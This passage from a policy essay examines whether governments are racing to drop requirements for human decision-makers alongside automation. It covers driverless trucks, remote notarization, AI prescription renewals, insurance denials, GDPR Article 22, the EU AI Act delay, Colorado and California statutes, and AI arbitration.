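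Paccar, which makes the trucks, was also an obstacle to that saving. Within weeks of Aurora's launch, it asked for a person in the driver's seat again. Aurora agreed, although it said the person would only observe and Texas did not require anyone to be there. So for a time Texas had the traffic, but Aurora still paid someone to sit in the cab.

### Why California lifted its ban

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in every automated truck. The governor's business office had warned legislators in a letter that other states were "actively positioning themselves to lure away California-based companies" (La, *Regulate driverless trucks*). Trucking unions supported the bill to protect jobs and safety, and one labour leader estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023).

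Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying existing law already gave the state enough authority over the trucks. He vetoed a second human-operator bill in 2024. The California Governor's Office's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) calls the choice between protecting workers and leading in technology a "false binary".

The DMV had published draft truck rules shortly before that second veto, and on 28 April 2026 it lifted the ban. Under the new rules, set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company goes through three stages:

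1. It tests its trucks with a safety driver for 500,000 miles.
2. It tests them without a driver for another 500,000 miles.
3. It applies to run a commercial service, with a written case that the trucks are safe.

Only 100,000 miles at each testing stage have to be driven in California, according to the Assembly's paper, so up to 800,000 of the million miles can come from Texas or elsewhere. Recognizing out-of-state miles makes it cheaper for companies that operated elsewhere during the ban to return to California.

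The governor's staff cited lost business, in writing, as a reason to oppose a human requirement. This is good evidence of competition, though the veto messages gave other reasons. The DMV's announcement is mainly about safety but also mentions "opening the California market" to driverless freight. The Assembly's paper bases its case on road deaths and public trust. In Norway, a parliamentary majority came to support relaxing the crew rules as ships left. California's legislature heard the same kind of warning but twice voted to require human drivers, and the same governor vetoed the bill each time.

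The new rules still require people, but those people can work outside the truck and even outside the country. Someone must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and a remote driver or assistant must be a human with a driving licence. The DMV told the Assembly's committee that it accepts foreign licences, so companies can employ these people abroad. A trucking company could therefore meet a human requirement at foreign wages, much as shipowners do on second registers.

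Activity has begun to return. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August 2026, and by September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026) reported. The permits did not yet allow any company to run a truck without a driver.

The rules may not last, because the truckers' union sued on 5 August to have them repealed. Teamsters California (2026) argues that the DMV used a shortcut meant for minor rules, those with costs or benefits under $50 million in the first year, and made what the union considers an absurd claim that no jobs would disappear. According to Missoula Current, the union's case also relies on the prediction that companies will invest hundreds of millions of dollars in California because of the change. The union therefore agrees with the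 governor's business office that the rules affect where companies invest, but disagrees about whether the investment is worth having.

Xavier Becerra, who promised during his campaign for governor to reverse the truck rules, won the election on 3 November (Kuang 2026, *It's official*). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so California could restore its ban within a year of lifting it.

Texas has meanwhile become a little stricter. Since 28 May 2026, companies that carry goods or passengers in automated vehicles have needed the state's authorization, under a law described in the Texas DMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). Texas still doesn't require a driver, but for now the two states' rules are closer than they were two years ago. Texas tightened its rules after it had won the business, as Singapore did with its ship register.

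### Notaries on video

A notary checks the identity of the person signing a document, such as a deed or a power of attorney, and that they are signing willingly. American states traditionally required the signer to appear in person. Virginia passed a law in 2011, in force from July 2012, that let its notaries make these checks over live video for signers anywhere.

This law mattered far beyond Virginia because states had long accepted documents notarized elsewhere. Otherwise, a deed signed on a business trip might be worthless at home. California, for instance, accepts an out-of-state certificate under its civil code if the certificate follows the law of the place where the notary took the acknowledgment. A homeowner in Los Angeles could therefore call a notary in Virginia and use the document in California, although California's own notaries could not offer the same service. The Boston start-up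 Notarize built a national business this way, using notaries commissioned by Virginia.

Few other states followed quickly, even though, in the terms of the earlier insurer example, the old market stayed open and moving cost almost nothing. Montana passed a limited law in 2015, and Texas and Nevada followed in 2017. By early 2020 a little under half the states had laws allowing remote notarization. Then the pandemic closed offices, governors allowed video notarization by emergency order, and legislatures made the change permanent. More than forty states now have such laws. California passed one in 2023, but its notaries may have to wait until 2030 to use it, because the state must first build the technology to supervise them.

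States delayed partly because little money was at stake. Virginia caps the fee for an electronic notarization at $25, and most of that goes to the notary or the company, not to the state. A state that held out lost some small fees, but its residents could still buy the service from outside, so the delay was tolerable for everyone except perhaps local notaries.

Recognition was also less certain in practice than the statutes suggested. Most of the statutes on out-of-state notaries predate video calls, so a lender or title insurer might worry that a court would reject a mortgage signed over video. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2022 and 2023 that would have made every state accept remote notarizations, but neither passed the Senate. This uncertainty gave states a reason to pass their own laws even if they weren't trying to win business, because a state could reassure lenders and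 spare its residents a trip.

All these laws kept the notary and dropped only the requirement to be in the same room. The signer saves a journey, but somebody still has to pay for the notary's time. The case is therefore good evidence about recognition and about how long a government can tolerate outside supply, but poor evidence about whether governments would let software replace the notary. Software already does much of the checking by examining identity documents and asking questions drawn from the signer's records, so the notary's role could become nominal without further changes in the law.

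### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A 2024 state law makes this possible by letting Utah's AI office agree with a company to suspend particular rules for a limited time. Patients answer the software's questions, and it can renew about 190 common medicines that a doctor has already prescribed. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software may renew prescriptions without that check. The trial excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Federal law allows only individual practitioners to prescribe those, and no state can waive it.

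This comes much closer to removing a human decision than remote notarization does. The saving may also be proportionally large, because Doctronic charges about $4 for a renewal, while a visit to a doctor costs many times that.

But a patient has to be in Utah to use the service. American medical licensing generally depends on where the patient is, so a clinic in Nevada cannot send its renewals to Utah to avoid paying a doctor. If Nevada adopted the same waiver, its patients might get cheaper or quicker renewals, but the state would not win back prescriptions, because none had moved to Utah. Utah may still be competing for technology companies, which prefer to start where the rules allow it. But those companies can serve Utah's patients from offices in New York or San Francisco, so the state could gain few jobs.

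Other states can also learn little from a trial less than a year old, because the errors that matter most, such as a missed interaction between two drugs, may be rare and slow to appear. A state that copied Utah this early would be responding mainly to its own shortage of doctors, its politics or the company's lobbying. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go further by letting AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law, if the state authorized it and the federal drug regulator had cleared the system.

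### Insurance denials that need a doctor

States have been adding human-decision requirements for health insurers. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers can still use software to help with the decision, and can let it approve requests by itself.

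Other states acted quickly, with Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas all passing laws in 2025 that limit automated denials. Nebraska forbids insurers to make AI the sole basis for a denial, while Arizona's stricter law requires a medical director to review each one personally. Texas and Arizona had been the most eager to attract driverless vehicles, so they hardly had a general preference for keeping humans in charge.

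The difference probably comes from who is harmed and whether the business can leave. A state regulates the insurance policies sold to its residents wherever the insurer handles the claims, so an insurer cannot avoid the rule by moving its claims department. The people whose care the insurer refuses are voters in that state. A government that adds the requirement risks little and pleases many patients and doctors.

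An employer can avoid a state's human review requirement for insurers by paying its workers' medical bills itself and hiring an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law shields these plans from state insurance rules, and they cover more than half of American workers with employer health insurance. Employers mostly chose them for other reasons, long before AI was a concern. Still, a state that made human review very expensive might push a few more employers towards them.

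A required human decision may also be a formality. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report misleading and said that the system only sped up payment for routine tests. If a regulator accepted reviews that short, a law requiring a doctor's decision would cost an insurer almost nothing and would barely protect patients.

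### Did later states learn or compete?

The table includes the insurance rules as a comparison, although there the states were adding a requirement.

| Case | Could outsiders supply it? | Did activity move? | Did other states follow? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Testing yes, local rides no | Some testing, briefly | California did | 15 months after Uber left |
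| Driverless trucks | Testing yes, local freight no | Yes, largely to Texas | California did, perhaps temporarily | 9 years after the Texas law |
| Remote notarization | Yes | Yes, at first to Virginia's notaries | More than forty did | About 9 years to reach half the states |
| AI prescription renewals | No | No, patients must be in Utah | Too early to judge | Trial began in January 2026 |
| Doctors deciding denials | No | Little reason to | At least four did | About a year |

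Notarization was the only service that could be supplied entirely from outside a state, so if competition were the main force, the notarization rules should have spread fastest. The insurance rules spread fastest instead, although states had no business to win by adopting them. States evidently copy each other's laws within a year or so for ordinary political reasons, so a relaxation that spread equally fast would not by itself be evidence of a race to attract business.

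The rival explanation for California's truck rules is that the state waited, watched Texas and learned that the trucks were safe enough. Scott Moura, a Berkeley engineering professor, suggested something like this at the Assembly hearing in June 2026. In the slides for that hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Moura wrote that other states were generating operational experience while California was generating "regulatory experience", and named Texas as the strongest example.

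The timing only partly fits this. The DMV published its draft in August 2024, eight months before Aurora hauled its first driverless load in Texas. Anything California had learned by then came mostly from trucks with drivers on board. But the final rules do allow for learning, because a company must build a record at each stage before moving to the next.

In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. A state mainly concerned with keeping companies would probably have been more lenient. The state also learned from the limits of its own rules. Until 2026 its only formal penalties were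 to suspend or revoke a permit, but the new rules also let it shrink a company's fleet or restrict its hours and routes.

California also moved slowly. Its rules for all classes of autonomous vehicle took eight or thirteen years, depending on the starting point, according to an industry representative quoted in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* The article also reports that at least 26 other states have less prescriptive frameworks.

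Even so, the truck rules come closer than the other cases to the process Brandeis described. The governor's business office opposed requiring a human operator partly because it feared losing companies to other states, while the public seems to have wanted to keep the driver. Teamsters California cites a poll in which four in five of the state's voters supported requiring a human operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. The union cited the poll during a lawsuit, so it may not be a neutral source, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned cheaper freight. But the legislature's two votes also suggest that the public wanted to keep the driver.

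Becerra will have better information than Newsom had, because Aurora and Kodiak now hold permits in California and the state will be able to count the trucks and jobs that leave if the ban returns.

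## Are laws requiring a human reviewer spreading or retreating?

Governor Newsom twice vetoed bills that would have required a human operator in every automated truck in California, but on 30 September 2026 he signed a law that bars employers from letting software alone decide to fire people. Governments elsewhere have also moved in both directions since 2024, repealing one law on human review of automated decisions, delaying another, narrowing a third and adding several.

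| Law or proposal | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | European Commission proposed loosening it | In force, not yet changed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Delayed | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Narrowed the British version of Article 22 | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Repealed | Never took effect |
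| Colorado SB 26-189 | Added a qualified right to human review | Applies from January 2027 |
| California SB 7 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Never became law |
| California SB 947 | Added human review of firing and discipline | Signed in September 2026 |
| Federal bar on state AI laws | Removed from a budget bill in July 2025 | Not enacted |

The European directive on platform work and the state laws requiring doctors to decide insurance denials also belong among the additions.

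### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

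Because of the word "solely", a bank could have a clerk nominally approve each result and argue that the article no longer applied. The European Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

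In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package that amends many laws at once. Article 22 has an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. If "necessary" means that there is no other way, a bank that could have used a loan officer cannot rely on this exception. The proposal would have let firms rely on it even where a person could have made the decision. The Commission justified the package by citing "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

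National governments, which have to agree to the change, resisted it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the structural changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the country chairing the talks, lists more than a dozen changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. It also reports that many governments did not want simplification to revise the law's core principles. Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification* reports that McGrath, a commissioner, blamed member states for weakening the proposal.

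The Commission appealed to competitiveness, but the governments that would supposedly have gained from the change mostly declined it, which is the opposite of what Brandeis described. Article 22 could still change when the governments negotiate with the European Parliament. Ireland, which took over the chair in July, hoped for an agreement by the end of the year, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026).

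### The delay to the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a person to make each decision. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The strictest provision covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, and generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

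These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed them. The rules for most high-risk uses, such as software that analyses CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025), will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

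Some systems will remain exempt for much longer. If a company has put even one unit of a system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A firm that launches CV-screening software in November 2027 therefore has a reason to avoid significant changes to the design. For some regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where other EU law already gives equal protection.

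The regulation's stated reason for the delay is compliance cost. The technical standards for compliance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. Nothing in the stated reasons suggests that human oversight had failed or was not worth having. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

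Council of the EU (2026) traces the delay back to a call from European leaders in October 2024, made in response to two reports on the European economy. One was Mario Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in productivity and investment. This is a loose form of competition between jurisdictions, because the delay saves money for firms that would have stayed anyway. A bank could not have avoided Article 14 by moving to New York, since the act covers systems used in the Union wherever their makers are based.

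### Britain narrows the right

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the European Union. In 2021 a task force of Conservative MPs, set up to find regulatory benefits from Brexit, recommended deleting it. Most respondents to a government consultation opposed deletion, and ministers decided to rewrite the article instead. A Labour government enacted the rewrite in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version took effect in February 2026.

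The old rule barred firms from fully automating a significant decision unless one of the three exceptions applied. Firms can now generally do so, provided that they tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The act also defines a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, which should make nominal review harder to defend.

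Reviewing only disputed decisions can save firms a lot of money, as in the earlier platform example. Ministers promoted the act mainly as a way to help the economy and valued it at £10 billion over ten years, but most of that came from measures unrelated to automated decisions, such as digital identity services. An insurer would gain little by moving to Britain to use the new rule, since its European customers would keep their rights under the GDPR. Britain was probably lowering costs for its own firms.

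The need to keep EU approval of its data protection probably limited how far Britain loosened its rule on human review. Data moves freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission judges British protection adequate. Ministers repeatedly said they wanted to keep that status, and deleting the right to human intervention would have put it at risk. The Commission renewed its approval in December 2025, after the act had passed. Other countries that depend on European data may notice that Britain could loosen its rule somewhat without losing access.

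### What survived in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad American law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating, and to assess the systems' effects. People could appeal adverse decisions, and the appeal had to allow human review "if technically feasible", unless the delay would harm the person.

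When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, he said he was concerned about its effect on the state's technology industry and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed it once, from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the act. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It mostly keeps requirements to tell people when software has influenced a decision, along with rights to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision.

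The new right to review is stronger than the old one in one way but weaker in another, because a company now has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It was nearly always feasible for a lender to have a person look again at a refused $300 loan, but the lender may now argue that half an hour of an employee's time costs more than the loan would earn. This condition matters most for small decisions, where review costs the most relative to the sum at stake.

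When a company does offer review, however, the act requires the reviewer to look at the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, "not default to the system output", and have the training and authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves refusals without opening the files would not qualify. This is one of the most detailed attempts in any statute to rule out human review in name only.

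The new act has large exemptions. It treats insurers as complying if they are subject to an existing Colorado insurance law on algorithms and discrimination. Most of it does not apply to health providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, except in decisions about employment. Holland & Knight (2026) describe protections for particular industries as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and only after giving a company 60 days to correct a violation in most cases. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of an employee.

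### Why Colorado changed its law

According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that the 2024 act would cause companies to avoid doing business in the state. This prediction was hard to test because the act never took effect. The software company Palantir did move its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, but its announcement didn't explain why. Florida has no personal income tax, which attracts executives regardless of the state's AI laws.

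Moving its headquarters would not have freed a company from the act anyway. The act, like its replacement, protected people in Colorado, so a company in Miami that turned down applicants in Denver would still have had to comply. A company could have avoided the act only by not serving or hiring people in Colorado. Some small software firms might have done that, since the state has less than 2 per cent of the country's population.

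President Trump added to the pressure in December 2025 with an executive order that criticized Colorado's act by name and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued over the act. Colorado replaced it after "two years of delays, unsuccessful amendments, and a federal lawsuit" (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). The lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

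Industry lobbying, a reluctant governor and a federal campaign all pushed the same way, so there is no good way to tell how much the fear of losing business added. The replacement for the 2024 act seems more a compromise than a surrender, because Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both, kept a right to human review.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's legislature first passed a No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, in 2025. The bill would have required employers to notify workers before and after using automated systems in employment decisions. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on software for adverse decisions and required them to provide human review (California Employment Law Report, *New 2026 Employment Law Requirements in California*, 2025).

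Newsom vetoed it that October. HR Dive reports that he shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill's restrictions were too broad and that it did not directly address misuse. He was objecting to compliance costs and drafting, and did not say in those remarks that employers would leave, although his business office had said that about trucking companies two years earlier.

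He had been more open about competition in April 2025, when he wrote to California's privacy regulator that its draft rules on automated decisions could threaten the state's dominance in technology. The regulator narrowed the rules before its board adopted them that July. From January 2027, a business that uses software in place of human judgement for decisions such as lending or hiring must generally let people opt out or let them appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

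Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 7, followed it with SB 947 in 2026. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from his office, describes the bill's main provisions. An employer may not use AI as the sole basis for firing or disciplining someone. If software was the main evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision. Workers can find out whether AI was used and ask to see the data behind it.

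The bill passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10. The state's labour federation was its official sponsor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office quoted him as saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. Laws signed that month take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set their own date, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

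Newsom was governor in both years, so a change of party or government cannot explain the different result. The second bill addressed part of his complaint by focusing on firing and discipline. It was also cheap to accept, because a warehouse in Fresno needs local workers, and having a manager check a dismissal costs very little compared with employing someone for a year. Automated trucks are a much harder case, because requiring a human means paying someone for every hour of driving.

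### The attempt to block state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Congress has still not passed a general ban on state AI regulation. Trump's executive order of December 2025 is a weaker tool, because a president can sue states and threaten to withhold federal grants but cannot repeal state laws by order.

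OpenAI complained to the federal government about a "patchwork" of state rules, and Google asked for pre-emption of state laws on the most advanced models. Their main argument was competition with China. Pre-emption would also end competition between states over AI rules, because states would have no such rules to loosen. If companies could make states give way by threatening to leave, they would need Congress less. Their campaign suggests that the threat often fails, probably because leaving would cut large companies off from customers they need in California or New York. The companies may also want protection from future laws, or a single set of rules.

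Federal pre-emption could end human-decision requirements in dozens of states in a day. Someone who later counted the states without such a requirement might mistake this for a race to the bottom, even though no state had chosen to drop its rule.

### Do countries have to give up rules to compete?

Supporters of looser rules see AI development as a race in which safety rules slow developers down, rivals abroad will not wait, and whoever gets ahead may stay ahead. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that year that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go to places whose rules encourage AI development.

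Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri argues that giving up rules to win the race makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers down a lot, and getting ahead with few safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri thinks all three are false. Leads seem to be short, since the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On the economic cost of rules, Abiri relies partly on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weak technology industry mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. As for safety, dangerous capabilities soon spread to rivals and criminals, so a country that drops its safeguards faces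 the same risks with less protection.

The evidence that leads are short is stronger than the evidence that rules impose little burden. One survey that Abiri presents as early data on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets, a different market. Abiri also mentions that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, which shows that China regulates AI too, but also that a review can hold a developer back for months. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing American banking reforms that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

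Neither side's argument fits human review of decisions very well. Requiring a person to re-examine a refused loan does not slow the training of a new model, so a government can keep the requirement without falling behind in AI development. But Abiri's best examples of rules that pay for themselves involve clearer procedures and faster approvals, while human review means paying a reviewer for each case, even if careful drafting makes the reviewer more useful.

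Past threats to leave give Abiri some support. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI has since opened several offices there. In one survey, 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the reasons given were shortages of capital and specialist staff. Anthropic's warning that American developers might have to relocate overseas concerned the supply of electricity.

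### Which way the laws are moving

Of the changes in the table, only Britain's took away a protection that people already had. Colorado repealed an act that had never taken effect, and the EU postponed rules that had not yet started to apply. In January 2027, workers in California and many residents of Colorado will gain new rights to human review.

Broad requirements have done worse than narrow ones. Colorado's first act and the AI Act both covered many industries at once, which gave all of them a reason to lobby. The requirements that passed most easily each cover one kind of decision that people fear, such as being fired or refused medical treatment, and have the support of unions or doctors. Governments have also been more willing to promise human review on request than to require it for every decision. Britain moved directly from requiring review to providing it on request, and Colorado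 now puts conditions even on review by request.

Politicians often mention competitiveness when they loosen these rules, but there is little sign that activity had moved first. Firms usually could not escape the rules by moving, because the rules protect people where they live or work. Politicians mostly feared higher costs for business in general, or slower growth than in America or China. Such fears can still lead governments to lower a standard. Research on American environmental enforcement found that governments may respond to their rivals whether or not many firms have moved.

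A few years of statutes are weak evidence of the long-term trend. The American laws are not independent of one another, since the same companies, unions and federal officials fought over all of them. The human also still accounts for a modest share of the cost of most of these decisions. That share will grow as software makes the rest of the work cheaper, and firms may then press much harder against the requirements. Such pressure can take a long time to work. Norway loosened its crewing rules only in 1987, more than a decade after the tanker market collapsed.

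Statutes also don't show whether anyone is really reviewing the decisions. The German credit agency's scores shaped lending for years before a court ruled that Article 22 covered them. Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many companies the state has pursued under the new act and how many it has allowed to correct a violation. The act does not require anyone to count how many people asked for a human review or how often the reviewer changed the result.

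## Does the same pressure reach ministers, judges and other officials?

The laws on human review mostly bind companies, which can at least threaten to leave. Governments also require humans to serve as ministers, judges, tax inspectors and legislators, and the people subject to these officials are much less mobile. A shipowner in Athens can register ships in Liberia without moving there, but residents of Athens cannot choose another country's tax inspectors or criminal courts. To get different officials, they would usually have to emigrate, and fewer than 4 per cent of the world's people live outside the country where they were born.

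The third step in the feared sequence, in which activity moves, therefore rarely applies to public office. If Greece let software assess its income tax, Portugal would lose hardly any taxpayers. Portugal might still automate its own tax office to save money, but Greece would not have forced it to.

### Where people can choose their officials

Businesses can sometimes choose their judge. Until 2017, the owner of an American patent could sue a company in almost any federal court district where the company sold its products. By 2015, more than 40 per cent of the country's patent suits were filed in the district around Marshall, a small town in eastern Texas, where judges moved cases along quickly and were reluctant to end them before trial. The Supreme Court then limited where patent owners could sue, and the district's share fell. A judge in Waco, also in Texas, soon drew more than a fifth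 of the country's patent cases by openly welcoming them. Courts can evidently compete for cases, and the side that sues may do all the choosing, but these courts competed through their procedures and nobody proposed replacing the judge.

A company deciding where to build a factory is also choosing which office will handle its permits, and delays are expensive. Suppose a $1 billion project costs 10 per cent a year to finance, so that six months of waiting costs about $50 million. An official who spends 100 hours on the file at $100 an hour costs $10,000. A government that wants the factory therefore has little reason to remove the official, and would do better to hire enough officials to clear the queue and give them good software. Pressure to remove them would become serious only if software did everything else in an afternoon and the project still waited weeks for an official's signature.

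Special economic zones go further, because a government can write separate business law for one district without changing the law elsewhere. Dubai's financial centre has its own English-language courts, with judges from countries such as England and Australia. Since 2011, companies with no connection to Dubai have been able to agree to use these courts. Dubai widened who could be a judge, much as open ship registers widened who could be a sailor, but the judges are still human and the ordinary courts still handle criminal cases.

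A zone could try software judges for commercial cases in the same way, though investors might worry about how long the permission would last. Honduras passed a law in 2013 allowing zones with their own rules and repealed it in 2022. The company behind Próspera, one of the zones, then brought a claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion.

### Choosing where to arbitrate

Commercial arbitration is the best test, because the parties choose nearly everything about it. Two companies agree, usually in their contract, that a private arbitrator will settle any dispute instead of a court. They also choose a seat, the arbitration's legal home. The seat's law fills gaps in the agreement, and its courts can annul the arbitrator's decision, called an award. A Brazilian buyer and a Korean seller can pick Singapore as the seat without ever going there.

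Arbitral awards are useful abroad because more than 170 countries enforce one another's awards under the New York Convention of 1958. If the Brazilian buyer loses and has money in Paris, the Korean seller can take the award to a French court, which may refuse to enforce it only on a few grounds. For example, it may refuse if the tribunal or procedure differed from what the parties agreed or, if they agreed nothing, from what the seat's law required. It may also refuse if a court at the seat has annulled the award or if enforcing it would offend French public policy.

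Moving therefore costs almost nothing and recognition is broad, two of the conditions that favour a race. But no well-known seat has clearly started one. In *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, Walters compared the arbitration laws of ten countries and territories and the European Union, all considered friendly to arbitration. None clearly provides for a robot arbitrator.

Some laws rule out an AI arbitrator. Scotland allows only an individual to arbitrate and France only a natural person, while other countries' laws only imply that an arbitrator must be human, according to Clyde & Co's *AI and Arbitration* (2025). Lawyers differ on how far the French rule, Article 1450 of the civil procedure code, extends. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) applies it without distinguishing between domestic and international cases. Chambers' *International Arbitration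 2025* (2025) treats it as a domestic rule and notes that Article 1508, which covers international cases, simply lets the parties designate the arbitrator.

Chambers is probably right, because the code lists the domestic rules that also govern international arbitration and Article 1450 is not among them. If so, French law requires a human arbitrator in domestic disputes, which can least easily go elsewhere, and leaves the question open in international ones. Competition probably did not produce this pattern, though it could have. Under Article 1450, a company or association named as arbitrator may only organize the proceedings, so the drafters seem to have been thinking about organizations.

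American law is also unsettled. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that the current Federal Arbitration Act does not allow courts to enforce awards made without human involvement, and proposes changes to the law, including rules on informed consent and judicial review. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, reads the 1925 act as basically requiring courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. That reading could help companies that had agreed to let software decide their disputes. California legislators have advanced a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

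England might develop a gap like the one Virginia's notaries used. Kessler, in *Can AI be an arbitrator?*, thinks that English law would probably not recognize an AI arbitrator's decision under its arbitration act but might recognize an AI award made under foreign law, unless a court found it contrary to public policy. Two London companies could then choose foreign law to get a decision that they could not get under English law. Kessler adds that they could instead agree by contract to accept a program's answer. That would not count as arbitration, so the winner could not use the New York Convention to collect abroad.

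French courts are especially open to foreign arbitral awards. According to Legal 500's *France International Arbitration*, they do not treat an award as belonging to the legal system of its seat, and may enforce one that a court at the seat has annulled. A country with strict arbitration rules therefore cannot be sure that annulling an award will prevent its enforcement abroad.

Small claims will probably go to software first, because doubt about whether foreign courts will recognise an award still costs more on large claims. In an invented example, software would save the claimant $200,000 in fees on a $10 million claim but add a 5 per cent risk that a foreign court refuses the award. That risk costs the claimant $500,000 on average, so a human arbitrator is the better choice. On a $100,000 claim where software saves $10,000, the same risk costs $5,000, so software is the better choice.

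There is no good evidence yet that companies choose an arbitration seat because it might let software decide disputes. In a 2021 survey by Queen Mary University of London, arbitration users most often said that a seat would be more attractive if it had more support from local courts, a more neutral legal system and a better record of enforcing awards. All three depend on the quality of the seat's human judges.

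### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers disputes, began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. AAA-ICDR (2025), as the association and its international division call themselves, limited it at first to construction disputes between two parties that need no hearing. It works as follows:

1. Both parties opt in and submit their documents.
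2. The system sets out its understanding of each side's case, and the parties check it.
3. The system drafts a proposed award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

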